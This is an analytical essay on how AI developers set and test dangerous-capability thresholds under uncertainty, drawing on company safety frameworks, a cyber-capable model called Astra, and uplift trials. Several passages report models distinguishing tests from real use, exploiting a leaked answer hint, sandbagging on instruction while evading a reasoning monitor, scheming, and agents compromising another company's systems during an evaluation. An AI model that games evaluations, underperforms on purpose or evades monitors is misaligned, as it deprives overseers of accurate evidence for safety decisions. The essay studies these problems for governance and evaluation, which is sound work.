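# Setting dangerous-capability thresholds for AI under deep uncertainty and ignorance

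## Capability thresholds and the kinds of uncertainty they face

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or autonomously attacking critical infrastructure. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Aviation engineers can rely largely on accident records and agreed models to set comparable thresholds. AI developers have few of either, so their thresholds rest partly on judgments that people dispute.

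### How the parts of a framework connect

To set a threshold, a company first identifies a threat, meaning a way a model could lead to severe harm. For example, a person with an undergraduate science degree could make a working pathogen with extended advice from a chatbot. The company then asks what abilities a model would need to make this possible. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each of its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", as the smallest set of abilities a model needs for the main foreseeable routes to severe harm.

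Next, developers test the model on tasks related to the threat and try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Because models keep improving between tests, Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds", which a model should cross before it can reach the critical level between two assessments. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety margin.

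If a model reaches the critical level, the developer applies safeguards. Some, such as filters on dangerous requests, limit what users can get out of the model. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run the model with every filter removed. The developer then decides whether to train the model further, use it inside the company, release it, or hold it back. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its levels. If a model reaches one, staff must judge whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and the company concedes that such assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

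OpenAI went through these steps within days in August 2026 for Astra, a model then in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The threat was cyberattack, and the threshold was the "Critical" level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which a model reaches, roughly, when it can break into many well-defended systems without human help. Preliminary tests and expert opinion did not establish that Astra could do this, but OpenAI could not rule it out. The company therefore tightened security around the weights, set monitors to watch the model's written reasoning, and paused every internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Other development continued.

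Companies could instead set a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever capability produces it. Aviation regulators do this when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), grants that a risk threshold has the most direct link to harm in society, but says developers find one hard to use because AI has no comparable history, it may fail in ways nobody has seen, and its interactions with society are hard to model. Capabilities are easier to measure, so they serve as what the Forum calls "an indirect proxy for risk". Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes the same substitution as a presumption that certain capability levels pose unacceptable risks without protective measures. Setting a capability threshold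 still requires an estimate of risk, because judging a level of ability dangerous involves assumptions about who would use it, against which safeguards, and with what result.

METR, a research organisation, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published *The Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, and that month sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised frameworks of their own. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve such policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. By then legislators had adopted the idea too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to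 define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The research centre GovAI says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company frameworks are among the foundations of the Californian and European rules and of New York's RAISE Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. In February 2026, however, Anthropic stopped committing itself to take alone measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Yet on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

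### Risk, uncertainty and what lies beyond them

Most later work on uncertainty starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique to be grouped in this way. A fire insurer faces risk because it knows about how many of ten thousand houses will burn this year, though not which ones. A company trying to judge whether its newest AI model will help somebody kill thousands of people faces uncertainty, because it has no large group of earlier models from which to estimate the probability.

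Knight also conceded that a person facing one isolated case will turn an opinion into odds and act on them as if they were measured. This seems to undercut the preceding argument, because a release decision looks like just such a case. But Knight was describing one person with one set of odds. A release decision concerns the developer, its rivals, several governments and the people who would suffer the harm, and they may hold very different odds with no record to settle the difference.

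Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes include that disagreement in their definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They use the term for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities to use in it, or the value of the outcomes. Vincent Marchau and colleagues use essentially the same definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), and they include the case where analysts know only that they do not know. Any one of these problems is enough, so two governments that accept the same model and probabilities are still in deep uncertainty if they cannot agree on how bad each outcome would be.

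Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, distinguished four conditions of knowledge in *Keep it complex* (2010). They depend on how well people think they understand the likelihoods and how well they think they understand the possible outcomes.

| | Outcomes seem clear | Outcomes are in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods seem clear** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Likelihoods are in doubt** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

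Risk and uncertainty keep Knight's meanings. Ambiguity is disagreement over which outcomes matter and how to describe them, and it can persist after the event has happened. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, gives the example of genetically modified crops, where much of the dispute was over whether harm meant damage to health, to ecosystems, to rural livelihoods, or to farmers' independence from seed companies. Ignorance is not knowing all the possible outcomes. For example, chemists long thought halogenated hydrocarbons were inert and benign, and the early warnings about the ozone layer came from outside formal risk assessment.

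Stirling cautions that the grid's four boxes classify problems by how people regard the knowledge about them, not by how good that knowledge objectively is. Two experts can therefore put the same question in different boxes without either being mistaken. People who borrow the grid tend to leave out this caution.

### From a test score to a harm

Suppose that everything about a model were risk in Knight's sense. The yearly harm that it adds through one kind of misuse would then come out of a multiplication:

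*added harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift × harm per success*

Uplift here is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from having the model. A test score is evidence about that factor only, and the evidence is indirect. If experts differ tenfold on each of the first three factors, their combined estimates can differ a thousandfold, even before they consider how much harm a successful attack would do. The factors also differ in the kind of uncertainty they involve.

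Some of the doubt about a test score is risk, because testers can run the same questions many times and put a sound statistical interval around the score. That interval doesn't show whether the score reflects the model's full ability, which is a matter of uncertainty. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. If the model recognises the test, running it more times only repeats the error. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the company did.

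A model that can answer examination questions about pathogens may still not make a novice competent in a laboratory. Researchers can test what people are able to do with a model by running an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic used such trials to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the tasks it includes, a trial provides the group of instances that Knight found missing. But it cannot include a whole attack, and volunteers differ from terrorists in patience and motive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who want to make biological weapons.

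How many people would try depends on the hazard. Criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, so an analyst can count incidents and cautiously extrapolate. Biological attacks meant to kill on a large scale are so rare that there is hardly anything to count. The same link can therefore be close to a matter of risk for one threat and deeply uncertain for another. When the worry is a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, the would-be attacker is the model itself, and the analyst must estimate how likely it is to try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives its estimates in words, rating unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and certain harms "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These are considered opinions rather than frequencies, so a reader who disagreed could not check them against a record.

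In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), treats the possibility of misuse as depending on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Companies measure how well their safeguards work by paying outsiders to find ways around the filters and by attacking their own security systems. But attackers study the filters too, so a failure rate measured last month may not hold for future attacks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects its protections against known chemical and biological weapons to hold, but declines to guarantee it in "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

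Judging severity involves uncertainty about numbers, such as how far a new pathogen would spread, and also ambiguity about which harms count and how to compare them. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, NVIDIA adds unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's list includes child sexual exploitation and insecure code. Further model testing would not show which list is right, because the companies differ over what should count as a harm. Nor would it settle how to weigh an epidemic against what Anthropic calls "fundamental destabilization of global systems", or a harm to people now against one to people born later.

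The last problem is harms that nobody has listed. The multiplication must be repeated for each kind of harm and the results added up, so a harm missing from the list counts as zero. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, when the company's best public model was GPT-4. Within about a year, scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own aims) had come up as a dangerous capability with OpenAI's o1 model, and the framework did not cover it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, looks for further omissions and finds no explicit triggers for a cyberattack that disables biosafety controls in laboratories, or for a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Writing such a scenario down moves it from ignorance to uncertainty or ambiguity, which is real progress, but no list can include every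 harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes its reliance on such a list explicit by including "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the numbered claims on which its argument about misalignment rests.

### Why the condition decides the method

Methods that suit risk multiply the likelihood of each outcome by its magnitude and rank the options by the result. Stirling accepts these methods for airline safety statistics and familiar diseases but objects to their use elsewhere. His best evidence is a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny error ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Because this happened in one of the most mature fields of risk assessment, a single figure for the danger of a new AI model deserves less trust than the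 results of any of those 63 studies.

Some statisticians reply that it is always possible to obtain a probability. Stirling agrees that people can assign one, but denies that under uncertainty their assignments can yield a single objective value. This seems right, though stating a probability can still be useful. A company that releases a model has acted as if the product of all those factors were small enough, and writing its odds down would be more candid than leaving them implicit. The problem is presenting one party's odds as an objective finding.

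Under ignorance, even honest probability estimates mislead, because they cover only the harms that someone thought of. Google DeepMind, for example, deems a model acceptable if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the severe scenarios the company has listed. With good tests, that inference is sound for the listed scenarios, but it doesn't cover any others, and people can easily mistake clean results for general reassurance. Mengesha expects plans that depend on accurate forecasts to fail under deep uncertainty, either because the parties deadlock over the assumptions or because they proceed with too much confidence and the plan breaks when events depart from it.

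Under uncertainty, analysts can test a policy against many possible futures, as robust decision making does. Under ambiguity, they can record how the options rank according to different people's values, for instance through multicriteria mapping. Under ignorance there is less to calculate, and Stirling advises asking how easily people could reverse a step if it turned out badly. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Being able to withdraw a model gives some protection even against a harm no one thought to test for.

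## Wording the threshold

A company that fears its model could help someone make a pathogen can define its threshold in several ways. The threshold can be an ability, such as correcting mistakes in a laboratory protocol as well as a specialist would. It can be an outcome in a threat scenario, such as a biology graduate using the model to make a known pathogen. Or it can be a level of risk, such as ten extra expected deaths a year.

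### Ability, outcome or risk

Regulators of older technologies often state their limits as levels of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the US aviation limit on catastrophic failure as one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries combine two such limits and require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

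A limit stated in deaths or dollars would let an AI company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard. If the company instead sets a separate capability threshold for each domain, it may tolerate far more risk in one than in the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could avoid this by estimating the risks without setting a limit. Their better argument is that once a model is ready to sell, its developer has strong reasons to accept whatever risk it has found, and a limit fixed beforehand makes that harder. A risk limit also lets developers choose their own safeguards, so regulators don't have to prescribe measures that may soon be outdated.

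Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, which is the main objection to a fixed limit. A fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so motivated reasoning may bias the estimate instead of the limit. And someone has to decide how much harm to accept in return for the benefits of a general-purpose technology, which is a question about values.

Capability thresholds avoid some of this, but they leave out other factors that affect harm, such as how many people will attempt an attack. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, or too loose if many more people would attempt an attack than the company imagined. OpenAI now reports estimating both severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of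 control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules.

Outcomes in a threat scenario lie between the two. Analysts can usually estimate the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon more easily than the number of people it would kill. But deciding how high that chance may go is harder, because such a weapon might kill ten people or a million. Anthropic and OpenAI present their biology thresholds as capability thresholds, but both describe an outcome of this kind, since they specify what a certain kind of person could do with the model's help.

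Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier to measure than any of these. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because it is an even rougher guide to risk than capability. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

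So far OpenAI has published roughly half of a risk threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document sets a much lower bar, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Both definitions state a severity but no maximum probability, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an event or only one in a million.

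### The biology thresholds

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026. OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025, though the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further. Both policies distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

| | Known biological or chemical weapons | New weapons |
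|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, enabling them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without people |

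The thresholds depend heavily on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", which neither company quantifies. Suppose one model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, and another raises it from 10% to 20%. The first model multiplies the chance by ten and the second only doubles it, but the second adds over ten thousand times as much expected harm. Two companies would therefore disagree about which model had helped significantly if one measured the ratio between the chances and the other measured the difference.

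It is also unclear how many novices a model must help. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people had the necessary background, that range would run from a hundred potential weapon-makers to a million.

The companies also define the novice differently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background, which would include a programmer. OpenAI specifies a basic *relevant* technical background, which might exclude one. A model that could guide biology graduates through the work, but not programmers, would fit OpenAI's description, and people could dispute whether it fit Anthropic's.

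OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic names no baseline for known weapons, but for new ones it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed year matters because small improvements add up. Suppose a company permits an uplift of 0.01 percentage points, and each new model adds 0.004. The third model exceeds the limit if the company compares it with 2021, but no model ever does if the company compares each one with its predecessor.

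OpenAI's legal document helps a little by giving examples. A model that provides step-by-step procedures with specific parameters, or troubleshoots common failures unprompted, can still be in the lowest tier. It reaches the next tier when its advice resembles direct contact with a subject-matter expert and enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". The difference seems to be whether the advice works for the person following it, which a tester would find hard to judge from the model's answers alone.

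Anthropic is more exact about new weapons. It gives hundreds as an example of the number of world-leading specialists. The team it has in mind might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the weapon's consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The phrase "end-to-end" makes the threshold demanding, because the model must help the team get all the way from designing the agent to deploying it, including testing, formulation and dissemination where relevant. A model that replaced the specialist in design but was useless for dissemination might stay below the line. The "or" in OpenAI's definition makes its threshold easier to cross, since a model only has to meet one half of the definition.

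*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in April 2026, covers both biology and cyber. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels according to whether a model without mitigations may pose "heightened risk of severe harm". That decision depends on the meaning of "heightened", which on its own could cover anything from a barely detectable increase to a doubling. For each critical level, the framework sets out an approach to mitigation and recommended security levels. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to reserve these levels for the threats that warrant the strictest governance, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

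### "Many hardened" systems

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its table covers biological and chemical weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, including AI research. Anthropic says the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company ranks highest, and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere. Industry guidance on cyber risks is recent, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the first report in its series to address a single domain.

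OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with reasonable protection). It reaches "Critical" if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

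*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to the word "automating" in the High threshold. A model might make human hackers vastly more productive well before it could replace them, and the extra attacks would harm society either way. The critique also says the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. About sixteen months after publishing that wording, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

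The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how the company interpreted the wording of its own threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Those vulnerabilities might have been in its training data, so staff built another test from 20 severe flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack escaped the sandbox, the isolated space that is supposed to contain web content, and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

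These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system may not count as "many hardened real-world critical systems". A strict reading would also require successful attacks on targets such as a power grid's control software and a bank's network. The results could still meet a more generous reading, because huge numbers of computers run the same few browsers and operating systems, so a flaw in one exposes many systems. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also less strict than the original. It replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which allows people to choose the target and set up the tools.

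In this case the loose reading led to more caution. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, then released Astra on 3 September. But another company with the same evidence and threshold wording could have concluded that two targets are not many and applied only the weaker safeguards.

### Deriving an ability from a risk

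A company could reduce this vagueness by working backwards from the harm it is willing to risk. Koessler and colleagues describe three steps: set a risk threshold, model the routes from the AI system to the harm, and find the abilities at which the risk would exceed the threshold. US nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide what plants must install.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose society accepts 10 extra expected deaths a year from biological attacks that use a certain model. (Who has the right to accept them is a separate question.) Ten groups try each year, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. To keep things simple, assume that every group uses the model and gets past its safeguards. The extra deaths are then

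*groups × uplift × deaths per success*

and the permitted uplift is

*10 ÷ (10 × 10,000) = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.*

In this example, "significantly help" would mean raising a group's chance of success by more than one in ten thousand.

Now suppose the experts cannot agree on the inputs. Some expect one group a year and others a hundred, and their estimates of the death toll range from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

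| Groups trying each year | Deaths per success | Permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 percentage points, or one in ten million |

Everyone in this dispute accepts the same limit of 10 deaths, but the most permissive threshold is 100,000 times the strictest. A company that chose the middle row would be taking a position on two factual questions that it cannot settle.

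Averaging doesn't remove the difficulty, because the worst cases dominate the average. If a company thinks there is a 90% chance that a success would kill 10,000 people and a 10% chance that it would kill 1,000,000, the expected toll is 109,000, and the permitted uplift falls to about 0.0009 percentage points. That is roughly a tenth of what the company would allow if it used only its most likely figure. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the probability the company assigns to an outcome it considers unlikely.

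The uplift the company can tolerate also depends on its safeguards. If they stop 99% of the groups from getting any help, the company could tolerate an uplift of 1 percentage point among the rest and still stay within 10 deaths. A capability threshold therefore makes sense only with an assumption about safeguards, and the company needs to recalculate it if attackers learn to defeat those safeguards.

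The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change how many groups try. That may be wrong, since an encouraging chatbot could persuade people to attempt something they would otherwise have thought hopeless. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds without AI, a single additional group each year would add 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths, which uses up the whole allowance even if the model doesn't improve anyone's chances of success.

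The company still has to turn the permitted uplift into an ability it can test for, and it can hardly do so by experiment. If no volunteer could complete the task without the model, researchers would need about 30,000 volunteers to try with the model, and all of them to fail, before they could say with 95% confidence that the uplift was below 0.01 percentage points. So experts have to judge which observable ability, perhaps troubleshooting a protocol like a specialist, would raise an attacker's chances by the permitted amount. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the experts draw on near misses, smaller harms, trends and sensitivity analysis (changing one assumption at a time to see how much the answer moves). This helps, but the final wording will still depend partly on judgment.

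### Bayesian networks

In a January 2026 paper, researchers at Berkeley proposed using Bayesian networks to set cyber risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain, such as whether a model has an ability or whether an attack succeeds, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each box has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Given new evidence about one box, the laws of probability determine how much the probabilities for the others should change.

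Here is a small version with invented numbers. Suppose a model may raise a criminal gang's yearly chance of disabling a hospital's network by at most 2 percentage points. The gang's chance is 1% without help and 5% with a model that can automate the discovery of exploitable flaws. Before testing, experts think there is a 30% chance that the new model can do this. The gang's overall chance is therefore

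*0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%.*

This is a rise of 1.2 points, so the model is within the limit.

The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability would pass, and 20% of models without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises to

*(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%.*

The gang's chance of success rises by 2.6 percentage points to about 3.6%, which puts the model over the limit. The network connects a test result to a risk threshold without anyone having to decide what "many hardened" means. It also lets a single test count as evidence without being decisive, which fits OpenAI's use of several kinds of results to assess Astra.

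The weakness is in the tables. If the ability raised the gang's chance to 3% rather than 5%, the same test result would imply a rise of 1.3 points, and the model would be within the limit. Records of past incidents can supply some of these figures for common kinds of attack. They cannot show how much an ability helps if no attacker has had it before, so experts must estimate that. A network with twenty boxes may look more authoritative than a sentence in a safety framework but rest on the same opinions. But it lets a critic see which figure to dispute and calculate whether changing it would alter the decision.

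### How much confidence a line implies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues that the companies' frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. The wording partly supports this, because a company that writes a threshold seems to imply that models below it are safe enough, that its staff can tell which side a model is on, and that they will know how to make a model above it safe. But Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or what mitigations it would then need. When OpenAI defined its Critical thresholds in 2025, it had not worked out which safeguards would suffice for them, and it promised to halt further development until it had.

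The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless defends thresholds set in advance, and the incentives that Koessler and colleagues describe are a good reason to agree with it. OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence for this position. OpenAI had already defined Critical, so its staff could compare the results with that definition when a valuable model was nearly ready, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release. The threshold was only part of the reason, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber evaluation, but a company that had promised nothing would have found it easier to carry on.

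MIRI's charge of overconfidence is strongest against a company that treats every model below its threshold as safe. It is weaker against a company that uses the threshold to trigger precautions and sets it low because it is unsure. Abandoning detailed thresholds would not remove the overconfidence either. Instead of a fixed list of controls, Anthropic now asks developers above a threshold for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it concedes that companies may differ widely on what counts as a good argument. Companies could answer part of the objection by publishing the assumptions behind each threshold: how many people they expect to attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would fail, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Someone who expected a hundred attempts a year where the company had assumed ten could then calculate that the permitted uplift should be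 ten times smaller.

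## Reading test results against the threshold

A company that tests a model against a threshold can find that the model has reached it, that the model has not reached it, or that the evidence supports neither conclusion. The second finding requires a rule-out, meaning evidence strong enough to say that the model lacks the dangerous ability. In the third case, the company can only say that it cannot rule the ability out.

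In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack but had not reached the High level for AI self-improvement. In biology, the tests suggested that Astra had reached the High level but did not settle whether it could help a novice make a weapon, so OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily".

A framework may require the same response to an uncertain finding as to a positive one. In May 2025, Anthropic required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one.

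### Automated tests

OpenAI believes that a novice who wants to make a known pathogen mainly lacks practical laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. It therefore gives its models four sets of questions about laboratory technique and failed experiments. On three, the cutoff is a score that only about a fifth of human experts exceeded. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the cutoff is the score a model would earn by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

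| Test | Questions | Cutoff | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to decline many questions like these, but a user who got around the refusals could still draw on the model's knowledge. Counting refusals as correct therefore gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. Astra passes two of the four cutoffs on the plain scores and three when refusals count as correct. The third is on the tacit-knowledge test, where the change raises Astra's score from well below the cutoff to well above it.

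OpenAI adds that the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated, meaning that recent models score too highly for it to distinguish between them, and that the test on unpublished protocols may be nearly saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a cutoff, but not how far past it the model is. A high score also doesn't show that a novice could use the answers.

Scores can also be too high because the model has seen the answers. In one cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra the description of a browser flaw from 2023. Astra failed to exploit it, but then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that to take control of the program. In a biology test, some early versions of Astra worked out that only one of five candidate proteins was correct because the testers had left the phrase "single_true" in a variable name. Mistakes like these make a company more likely to conclude wrongly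 that a model has reached a threshold.

Poor elicitation has the opposite effect and is a bigger threat to a rule-out. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound, since other prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. In its test of Astra against a browser, Astra first broke in after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure.

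A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A cutoff of 75% would have given opposite findings about the same model. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests like this, in which the model was following instructions. But the company concedes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably, so a low score is weaker evidence when a model might have a reason to hide what it can do.

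### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 30 times, each attempt independent of the others, and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. To find the 95% upper bound, the testers look for the success rate at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)<sup>30</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095*

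The bound is therefore about 10%. With 300 failures in 300 attempts, the same calculation gives about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of the bound.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. By the same equation, an attacker with a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. In general, testers who see only failures cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, that an attacker making the same number of attempts will probably succeed. This matters a lot for cyberattacks, where another attempt may take only some computing time and the attacker can often tell at once whether it worked. It matters less for a pathogen if every attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

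Small samples leave very wide bounds on a model's success rate. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges it was given in Irregular's hardest category. If those seven were a random sample of similar targets, Astra's success rate on them could still be as high as 35%.

Neither bound applies to a model that is elicited better. The success rate *p* is for a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and time limit, and changing any of these gives a different *p*. A model might succeed 0.5% of the time with the testers' tools and 20% of the time with an attacker's. Three hundred failures with the testers' tools would be unsurprising, and they would be no evidence about the success rate with the attacker's tools.

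Companies can allow for this with a safety margin. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an argument for a model's safety that includes one buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and another for further training that uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training. Once improvements use up the buffers, the company must make the argument again. This is sensible, but the size of each buffer is a forecast, and repeated failures by today's model can't confirm it.

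The bounds don't cover an untested task either. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The repetitions then add nothing, so the testers have only 30 independent results. The bound goes back up to about 10%, and it now applies to the share of tasks like the chosen ones that the model can do. The testers have no bound for a different kind of task, perhaps one involving a route to harm that nobody thought of.

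### A trial in the laboratory

A human uplift trial measures something closer to what the thresholds describe than a set of questions does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

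For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and the volunteers had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). People with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of significance. The completion rate was also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues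 combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

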